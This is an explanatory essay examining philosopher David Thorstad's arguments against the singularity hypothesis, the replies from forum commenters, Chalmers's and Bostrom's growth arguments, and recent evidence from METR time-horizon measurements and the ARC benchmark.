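# David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis and high estimates of AI risk

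## Thorstad's work and what he claims

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He studies bounded rationality, or how people with limited time and information ought to reason. He is also one of the better-known academic critics of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. Many longtermists think the best way to help the far future is to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of them rank AI first among the possible causes.

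One influential argument for that ranking starts from the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and human history changes fundamentally. Thorstad holds that nobody has made a good case for this hypothesis, and he has since criticised other arguments that AI risk is high.

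Thorstad took up the subject because a job required it. After a doctorate at Harvard, he went to Oxford in 2020 as a postdoctoral fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to effective altruism, and his contract assigned half of his time to longtermism. He stayed three years before leaving for Vanderbilt. Effective altruists funded most of the Oxford post, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk, supported his later research on power-seeking. He has never been a member of the effective altruism movement. He told Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that he admired the movement's work on poverty and global health and saw its turn to longtermism as a move towards projects with less evidence behind them.

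Thorstad first set out his central argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, an institute working paper from November 2022 (Thorstad 2022). A revised version appeared online under the same title in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024 (Thorstad 2024). He also started a blog in 2022, now called *Reflective Altruism*. Its long series "Exaggerating the risks" includes posts from 2023 on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. Thorstad followed these with a working paper on theorems about power-seeking in November 2024 and another paper on power-seeking in June 2026. He is also writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which combines many moderate objections in the hope that together they make a strong case.

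In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast episode recorded in October 2025, Thorstad explained why he began with the singularity. He said that around 2021 it was the only argument for existential risk from AI with enough scholarly weight to merit a reply, because the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had both defended it at length. He thought it was already losing popularity. He declines on principle to answer forum posts in journals, so the paper may not address the newer arguments that lead some readers to worry about AI.

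### What the singularity hypothesis says

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from Amnon Eden and colleagues, who edited a 2012 anthology on the subject. They define it as a claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

In Thorstad's account, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It grows through recursive self-improvement, in which a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in the 1960s. Some critics reject the argument at this point because they think "general intelligence" has no clear meaning. Thorstad has some sympathy with them but thinks the objection does little to settle the debate. He explained on Into AI Safety, crediting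 Chalmers, that one can instead predict runaway growth in scores on a set of a hundred reasoning tests and benchmarks. Anyone alarmed by the original prediction would find this one just as alarming.

The discontinuity would be very large. Thorstad cites the advocates Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such machines might upload every living person into digital form if things go well, but could make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will if things go badly.

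Thorstad attacks the remaining part, accelerating growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In his first example, intelligence grows 2 percent a year and would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In his second, it doubles every two years and would take twenty years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since going from 1 to 2 adds one unit and going from 2 to 4 adds two, but its percentage rate stays the same.

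Most advocates have something faster in mind. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest version is $I(t) = I_0\,T/(T-t)$, where $I_0$ is the starting level and $T$ is the date when the curve reaches infinity. Growth follows this curve when its percentage rate rises in proportion to the current level. If $T$ is 18 months away, the first doubling takes nine months, the next four and a half, and the next a little over two, with infinitely many doublings before month 18. Bostrom's model ends in much the same way. On Thorstad's reading, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

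The growth must also last. Thorstad illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, a pace that economists model as exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population by 2026. But growth slowed as people had smaller families, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

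The example illustrates that a curve that has been steep up to today is only weak evidence that it will stay steep over several more orders of magnitude, so anyone who expects the pace to hold needs a separate reason. It doesn't show that AI progress will also slow, since the causes would have to be quite different.

A definition this demanding makes the hypothesis easier to doubt. On Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained about people now defending a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI keeps improving until it matches humans but need not improve at an accelerating rate or far surpass them. He regards this as backpedalling and thinks the weak hypothesis is a different claim that needs its own discussion. He is right that the older literature claimed far more. But if the weak claim is different, an argument against the strong one does not refute it. A thousandfold gain over twenty years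 would also be an upheaval by any ordinary measure, even though Thorstad presents that pace as often too slow for an intelligence explosion, the period of accelerating growth that the hypothesis predicts.

### Timelines, speed and danger

Debates about AI risk tend to conflate when AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve afterwards, and how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe. These are separate questions. Human-level AI might arrive soon and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2080 and far surpass human level within months. An intelligence explosion might end well, and AI might still do terrible harm without one.

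The singularity paper is about how fast AI would improve. Earlier sceptics had mostly argued that machines would not reach human level any time soon, but Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that they may approach it. He notes that many AI researchers expect this and cites two surveys from 2016. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years in one survey, and by 2050 in the other. Those forecasts predate today's systems by years, but his argument doesn't depend on whether they are right. Evidence that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and keeps speeding up, would count against his argument, but a report that AI has overtaken people at some task would not.

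Thorstad offers no timeline of his own. When asked on Into AI Safety whether the AI boom was about to burst, he said he was hesitant about his ability to forecast, and that anyone who really knew would be trading on Wall Street. He criticised optimists for returning to the bold predictions that embarrassed the field after the 1950s and 1960s, and sceptics for repeatedly declaring that AI would never do some particular thing, only for AI to do it six months later.

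He was harsher about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. He called its authors serious people who could have done better. He thought they had packaged the work as a story for social media, and that the supporting research was either missing or below the standard their conclusions needed. He gave no date of his own, but said he seldom sees good reasons for thinking that radically superintelligent AI is "right on the horizon". His doubt is about superintelligence, so it is consistent with his willingness to grant human-level AI.

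He gave Pierson and Gibert a more general reason for his reluctance to forecast. He said a forecast combines three things: some sensitivity to the truth, random noise that grows with the difficulty of the question, and the biases of the forecaster and the forecaster's community. When the question is the fate of humanity, the sensitivity is slight and the noise and bias are large, so a rational listener should ignore nearly all of what the forecaster says. But he said listeners will not do that if the forecaster is a professor. Thorstad sees signs of noise in the widely scattered answers to surveys about extinction, and signs of bias in the way whole communities shift their estimates together by orders of magnitude.

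The hosts suggested that if community estimates are biased, a critic might help correct them by publishing his own. Thorstad agreed that correction is worthwhile and said it was why he writes, though only where there is a developed argument to correct. His model has the further difficulty that someone who discounts every forecast, including his own, has to fall back on whatever he thought before hearing any. Calling a hypothesis implausible also expresses a view about the future, even without a number.

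### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

How strong is the view, then? Between the working paper and the journal article Thorstad changed several of the phrases that state it.

| Point | November 2022 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The growth assumptions, in the abstract | "implausible" | "undersupported" |
| His approach to those assumptions | "denying" | "questioning" |
| The overall verdict, in the introduction | the case is "surprisingly thin" | "the balance of evidence tells the other way" |
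| The right credence until advocates produce strong evidence | "very low" | "low" |
| The falsity of the hypothesis | "should be uncontroversial" | the same, plus "though others may disagree" |

Most of these changes weaken his claims. Thorstad also added a passage saying that his reasons for doubt do not make the hypothesis physically impossible, but place a burden on its advocates that they have not met. The introduction, however, makes a stronger claim than before. The earlier version called the case for the hypothesis thin, which leaves the question open, while the later one says the balance of evidence is against it, which is a reason to reject it. Both versions give five reasons for doubting the growth claims and then reply to Chalmers and Bostrom.

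Thorstad says both that the singularity hypothesis is undersupported and that its falsity should be uncontroversial. The second claim needs more than the first, since many claims lack support without being clearly false. It also depends on the hypothesis having a low prior probability, which is the credence it deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. In a footnote added for the journal version, Thorstad explains that by an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one, with a low prior. A low prior and weak evidence together yield a low credence.

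Two readers can agree about every argument in the literature on an intelligence explosion and still disagree about whether to be afraid, because they started with different priors. Suppose, for illustration, that the arguments for an explosion would be ten times as likely to look this good if an explosion were coming as if it were not. A reader who started with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should end near 1 in 1,000, while one who started at 1 in 10 should end slightly above one half.

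When Sophie Gibert asked Thorstad how much of his disagreement with effective altruists came down to priors, he replied, "All of it, all of the disagreement is about priors." He described conversations in which both sides agree within an hour that the evidence is slight. He then calls the claims crazy, the effective altruists call them plausible, and neither side has anything more to add. A reader who does not find runaway growth strange to begin with can therefore accept every criticism Thorstad makes of Chalmers and Bostrom in the paper and conclude only that the hypothesis needs better arguments.

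### Why he gives no number

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has challenged Thorstad's criticism of another idea, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall steeply and stay low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad had written that this was probably false. Yetter Chappell replies in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that "probably false" is not enough. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so if a scenario would make the future enormously valuable, even a 1 percent chance of it can dominate the calculation. To exclude the scenario, he argues, a critic must show that its probability is vanishingly small.

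Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post of 26 December, called this move "the nontrivial probability gambit". He argued that one can invent endlessly many high-stakes scenarios, including one in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most of these scenarios exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and he was willing to put the carols scenario below $10^{-100}$. He concluded that a strong claim starts out with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to give it 1 percent must argue for doing so.

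The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell wrote that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1 percent as an illustration. He also rejected the rule about which side has to argue its case. He called it "stacking the deck" to treat one's own priors as the default until the other side provides extensive evidence.

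Thorstad replied on 29 December, explaining why he keeps probabilities out of his papers. He said that effective altruists like to state their credences, so when he writes for them he tries to be precise about relative plausibility, while academic readers want conclusions that the text supports. He does not think his papers justify any particular figure, and he expects that referees would make him delete one. He calls an argument "inconclusive" to let readers decide for themselves how weak it is. He added that most of them already find the claims he criticises less credible than he does, and he quoted a journal editor who had rejected his paper on power-seeking on the grounds that its targets were too weak to deserve a rebuttal.

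This explains the missing numbers, but Chappell had said he was asking for something else. He wanted the paper to tell readers that its conclusion depends on the probability being negligible, and that an unlikely scenario can still matter a great deal. Another commenter, David Mathers, drew the same distinction. After rereading the paper, he agreed that it did not make the point clearly, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it. Mathers also questioned how much one could infer from dismissive editors about a field in which Bostrom is among the most cited authors and Chalmers among the most distinguished. Chappell has the stronger argument on the main issue. The singularity paper is unclear in the same way, since the "low" credence Thorstad recommends could be 2 percent or one in a million, which would justify very different amounts of spending on safety.

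Elsewhere Thorstad concedes that the difference matters. He told a reader of his blog that even a 1 percent chance of literal extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own, and that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk require arguing for a figure a fair bit lower. He has also given a few estimates. As a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he gave a far lower probability of catastrophe than Carlsmith did. Pierson and Gibert recall him saying on another podcast that, if he had to choose, he would put existential risk this century a couple of orders of magnitude below the one in six proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. Taken literally, that is about 1 in 600 from all causes, or a sixth of the 1 percent he would find frightening.

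## Five reasons to doubt runaway growth in AI, and the replies

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could grow at the pace the singularity hypothesis requires. Many of the replies come from two discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, each under a summary of the paper, and Thorstad took part in both.

### A low starting probability

Thorstad begins with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior. Defenders therefore need what he calls "many excellent reasons" to expect sustained explosive growth. It is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it.

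Few people would dispute that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but Thorstad argues only briefly for how low the prior should be, by pointing to how unusual the predicted growth rates are. He does not count how many past growth processes of a given kind kept accelerating. His other four reasons could justify a low prior, but then the maxim adds nothing to them. Someone who has already lowered their estimate because ideas get harder to find should not lower it again because the claim is extraordinary.

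A commenter under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* questioned the prior, citing a 2020 analysis by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, it is not extraordinary to predict that this pattern will roughly continue. The commenter granted that hyperbolic economic growth does not entail a singularity in intelligence, but thought it would be unsurprising if intelligence also rose by a very large amount.

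In the other discussion, Thorstad rejected a similar appeal to history. He called it "deeply misleading" to describe accelerating growth as the norm for most of human history. In his view, the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, none of which was accelerating, and the fastest sustained growth on record is exponential. He also held that a singularity in the economy is a separate topic that he can leave to economists. Another participant answered that a series of ever faster modes sounds very much like acceleration.

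The appeal to history succeeds in part. Thorstad's own example of world population is a precedent for accelerating growth, but that acceleration ended, and no economy has grown a thousandfold in a few years. The record makes some further acceleration reasonable to expect, but it gives much less support to the claim Thorstad calls extraordinary, that growth will keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude.

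### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Economists describe this as falling research productivity, meaning that a fixed amount of research effort yields less progress. His examples come from several fields:

- In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one.
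- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.
- Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. The industry kept the pace by pouring in more people and money.

Thorstad thinks the decline would also affect AI systems doing research, because the main difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it. Once the easy discoveries are gone, a machine faces the same hard ones. He accepts that AI systems would have an advantage, since one cause of the decline is the growing stock of knowledge that a human has to master. But even a small decline per step becomes a large one when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

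The commenter who cited Roodman replied that progress can still speed up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The Moore's law figures illustrate how. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings. If the effort needed per doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling needed about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Companies met that demand by hiring more researchers. If the improved chips did the research instead, and each doubling of their capacity added 20 percent to the total effort, each doubling would arrive sooner than the last even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

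Thorstad accepts the logic. He wrote in the other discussion that diminishing returns are "of course" not decisive, because a defender can strengthen the growth assumptions to compensate, but he wants an argument for the stronger assumptions. The disagreement is therefore about how fast AI research gets harder compared with how much research effort better AI adds, and data on chips, drugs and crops cannot settle that.

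In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published some direct evidence in an assessment of research at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speedup. METR observed no strong diminishing returns. But it had no decisive evidence about the cause of the speedup, as EconoTimes noted in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

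This kind of evidence counts against Thorstad, but it covers about a year at one company. He claims that returns diminish over many rounds of improvement, and better tools can speed up progress for a while even as further improvements get harder to find.

### Bottlenecks

If one part of a process is hard to improve, it limits how fast the whole process can go. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and illustrates it with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can be sped up and the rest cannot. The algorithm can then become at most ten times faster.

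To see why, suppose the components take equal time and the whole run takes 100 minutes. If engineers make 90 of those minutes ten times faster, the run takes 9 + 10 = 19 minutes, a gain of about 5.3 times. If they make the same part a hundred times faster, it takes 10.9 minutes, a gain of about 9.2 times. Even if that part took no time at all, the other ten minutes would remain. In general, if a share $p$ of the running time becomes $s$ times faster, the overall gain is

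$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-p)$. A thousandfold gain would require speeding up at least 99.9 percent of the process.

Thorstad sees two likely sources of such bottlenecks. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so these may already be close to their best possible performance. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

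In the second forum discussion, a commenter objected to treating these as independent bottlenecks, because AI developers can often substitute one input for another. If data runs short, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. If algorithmic progress stalls, they can scale up. The commenter agreed that bottlenecks may exist and that forecasters should look for them, but denied that the interaction between inputs is a reason to doubt a fast takeoff.

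The objection works well against the arithmetic, which assumes that the slow tenth stays a tenth. Researchers who can run calculations almost for free will redesign their work to use more calculation and less of whatever is scarce. But they cannot always find a clever way around an experiment that needs a month of computing on a large cluster. Thorstad also overstates his case when he concludes that a single bottleneck would "halt" an intelligence explosion, since in his example the bottleneck only limits the speed of research. Research that ran ten times faster would still make a decade of progress in a year.

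According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no clear bottlenecks at Anthropic, but a doubling of speed is a weak test for them. If faster research produced the whole doubling, up to half of the process could have been impossible to speed up. A bottleneck in a tenth of the work would start to matter only at speeds several times higher.

### Physical limits

Thorstad's fourth reason is the expected end of Moore's law. As engineers pack more transistors into the same area, the circuit needs more energy and risks overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects interfere at smaller scales. Many forecasters expect the law to fail this decade, and most of the rest think it already has. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will "eventually" meet obstacles of this kind.

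Everyone in the debate accepts that limits exist. They matter here only if they apply before AI is far beyond human level, and Thorstad does not try to work out where they are. The end of Moore's law limits how much computing fits on one chip, but companies can still buy more chips and write better software. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics evidently allow human-level intelligence on very little power, even if no engineer knows how to build it.

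A commenter under Kruus's *Summary* asked whether Thorstad meant that energy costs had risen faster than computation, and said this claim would be important but false. Thorstad replied by citing the literature on heat in chips and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that advanced AI will need a revolution in energy. These sources support the view that superintelligence would use a great deal of energy, but they don't show that computation has become less efficient or that the energy would run out too soon.

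Whether growth would stop too soon to count as an explosion depends on how long an explosion must last. The same commenter saw no reason why it would need more than a few days. Thorstad answered that accelerating growth that soon stops would end up like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and lose control of their future. On that view, a limit at a hundred times human ability would come too late to prevent the loss of control. Physical limits are a better objection to the speed of an explosion, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, but they have little force against an explosion driven by software on existing hardware.

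### Does intelligence lag behind computing power?

Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance in several fields. He cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

Thorstad also argues from absurdity. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He thinks many readers will find that implausible. Anyone who accepts it must explain what "intelligence" means here, and why such a large increase in it would bring a matching increase in the ability to design better AI.

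He concludes that intelligence grows "sublinearly", or less than proportionally, in computing power, and that exponential growth in intelligence would therefore need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose intelligence grew as the square root of transistor count, which is a sublinear relationship. A 33 million-fold increase in transistors would still have made computers more than 5,000 times as intelligent, with a steady doubling every four years. His conclusion requires the much weaker relationship in Thompson's data, where each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount.

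Thorstad expected defenders to object that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor measures of intelligence. He invited them to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one.

### METR's time horizon as a candidate

A year after Thorstad's article, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a candidate, the "50 percent time horizon". This is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a one-hour horizon, for example, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. To estimate the horizon, the researchers time professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, run each AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.

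METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in one year and a thousandfold in three. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

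Taken literally, this meets Thorstad's challenge, but it is less clear whether it shows accelerating growth. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is an acceleration, but hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep falling. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, already put growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November, growth had neither slowed nor sped up further.

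There is a deeper problem with the unit. METR's standard model for a system with ability $\alpha$, attempting a task that takes a human time $t$, is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t .$$

The odds are even when $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\beta$ fixed, steady gains in ability on this scale appear as exponential gains in the horizon. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks. He also showed that if the horizon were equated with ability, the upgrade from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

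The same reasoning undermines Thorstad's examples. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in those odds. Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on whether one plots Elo or odds, and neither is obviously the true measure of chess ability. So neither the straight lines in Thompson's survey nor METR's exponential can settle whether Thorstad's fifth reason is right.

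Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but see no guarantee that the relationship between the time a task takes people and its difficulty for AI will hold for longer tasks.

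Thorstad's demand that defenders connect their measure to the ability to design better AI may be the more useful test. METR's own cautions are relevant to this test. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Half the failures still have to be found and repaired, and the rest may be harder to fix. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon ranged from under two hours to over twenty.

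METR's November update included work closer to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's curve with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

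A constant gap of that size would only delay the trend by a year or two. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and his comparison relies on estimated METR scores. Still, the mismatch supports Thorstad's suspicion that a measure can grow exponentially while the ability to improve AI grows more slowly. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against that suspicion, and it comes from progress in AI itself, which is closer to what the hypothesis is about.

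### The ARC test

Thorstad suggests another measure in a footnote. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and proposed measuring it with visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched this version of its test in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so with a special test setup and scored 70.3 percent on the standard one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's software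 and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's.

Scores on the standard setup rose more than seventyfold in eight months, an apparently explosive increase, but they can now rise by less than half their current level because the maximum is 100 percent. The scores of any steadily improving system would follow a similar S-shaped curve: near zero while the games are too hard, rising steeply as the system becomes able to play them, and then flat at the top. Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth in the underlying ability could all produce that shape. A system that just manages every game and one a thousand times more capable would both score 100 percent, so the scores do not show whether ability is growing in the way Thorstad accepts or the way he doubts.

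## The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom, and a newer defence

A strong argument that growth will be fast could still outweigh Thorstad's five reasons. He examines the two arguments that philosophers have developed furthest, one in a 2010 paper by David Chalmers and the other in a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and thinks neither is strong enough.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

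Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, starts from Good's idea that each generation of machines would create a more intelligent one. To argue that this process would continue, he relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose engineers build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 steps, the latest machine is a thousand times as intelligent as the engineers. The steps must also be quick, since 73 steps of six months each would take more than 36 years.

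If proportionality fails even slightly, so that each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence levels off at less than 2.7 times its starting level, however many steps follow.

Chalmers defends the thesis in a few lines. He thinks a 10 percent gain in ability would probably lead to a gain of much more than 10 percent in the next generation, and he cites Alan Turing as an example. He treats the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

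Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the beginning of computing. At that stage nobody had yet made the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks, so even sceptics would expect large returns. They deny that such returns continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence does not reliably bring design ability. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the example fails because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person no longer looks small.

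Both objections succeed against the example, but the proportionality thesis could still be true for other reasons. For instance, a commenter under Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and that developers have repeatedly built superhuman systems, as in chess and Go, once they found the right way to train them. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how much harder each further step becomes, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

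### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He divides the speed of progress into two quantities:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort spent on improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this quality-weighted effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Doubling optimization power doubles the rate at which intelligence grows, and doubling recalcitrance halves it.

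To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that optimization power rises in line with the system's intelligence $I$ and that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. A simple version of the model reproduces the figures that Thorstad quotes from him. Set $I = 1$ at the moment when the system contributes as much effort as all its human developers together, keep the human effort constant, and let $a = \ln 2/18$ per month. Then

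$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{a(1+I)}{1/I} = aI(1+I), \qquad t = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{2I}{1+I}.$$

In the bracket, 1 is the human effort and $I$ is the system's. As $I$ grows without limit, the fraction $2I/(1+I)$ approaches 2, so $t$ approaches 18 months. The table keeps the same starting speed and changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | $dI/dt$ | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
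|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as $1/I$ | $aI(1+I)$ | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | $a(1+I)$ | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to $I$ | $a(1+I)/I$ | 15.4 months | about 2,100 years |

The times for the first doubling differ by a factor of about two, and the times for a thousandfold gain differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone who watched only the first doubling would have little idea which row described the future. These figures illustrate Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, so Bostrom's argument depends on his evidence that recalcitrance will stay low or fall.

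Thorstad finds some of that evidence plausible but thinks it shows less than its proponents claim. If the first human-level AI is a computer simulation of a human brain, engineers might soon simplify it or simulate other brains. They could train a system on everything in the Library of Congress, or run it on more and faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements may well happen, but sees no reason to think they would continue over several orders of magnitude. Bostrom himself concedes that work on brain simulations may soon meet diminishing returns.

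Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that its knowledge "has only taken us so far". This argument is too hasty, because no human has read more than a tiny part of the library, and language models gained a great deal from reading at that scale. Still, developers can go from training on little text to training on nearly all of it only once, which supports his main point.

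Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight could produce superintelligence, or that AI could become good enough at general reasoning to redesign itself. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis, offered without evidence. Later developments have supported the second suggestion more than the first. AI systems now contribute to AI research through fairly general skills such as programming, so the open question is how far the resulting gains compound.

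### What Moore's law implies about recalcitrance

Bostrom's remaining evidence is historical. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubled every 18 months while developers' effort stayed roughly constant, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with better software. If the same effort adds twice as many units of capacity in each period as in the one before, the effort per unit halves with every doubling, and recalcitrance falls as $1/I$.

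Thorstad replies to Bostrom that effort was far from constant, given the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, and that intelligence grew much more slowly than hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, strongly in the case of intelligence, and that Bostrom's model would then not yield even exponential growth.

The correction about effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than Thorstad suggests. Each doubling of chip capacity took about 14 percent more effort than the one before, but it also added twice as many units. The effort per unit therefore fell by about 43 percent with each doubling, compared with the 50 percent that Bostrom's assumption requires. With the corrected figure in the equation above, intelligence still goes to infinity, at about month 23 instead of month 18. Thorstad is right that the effort per doubling rose, but he and Bostrom both define recalcitrance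 as the effort per unit, which fell steeply on the chip figures.

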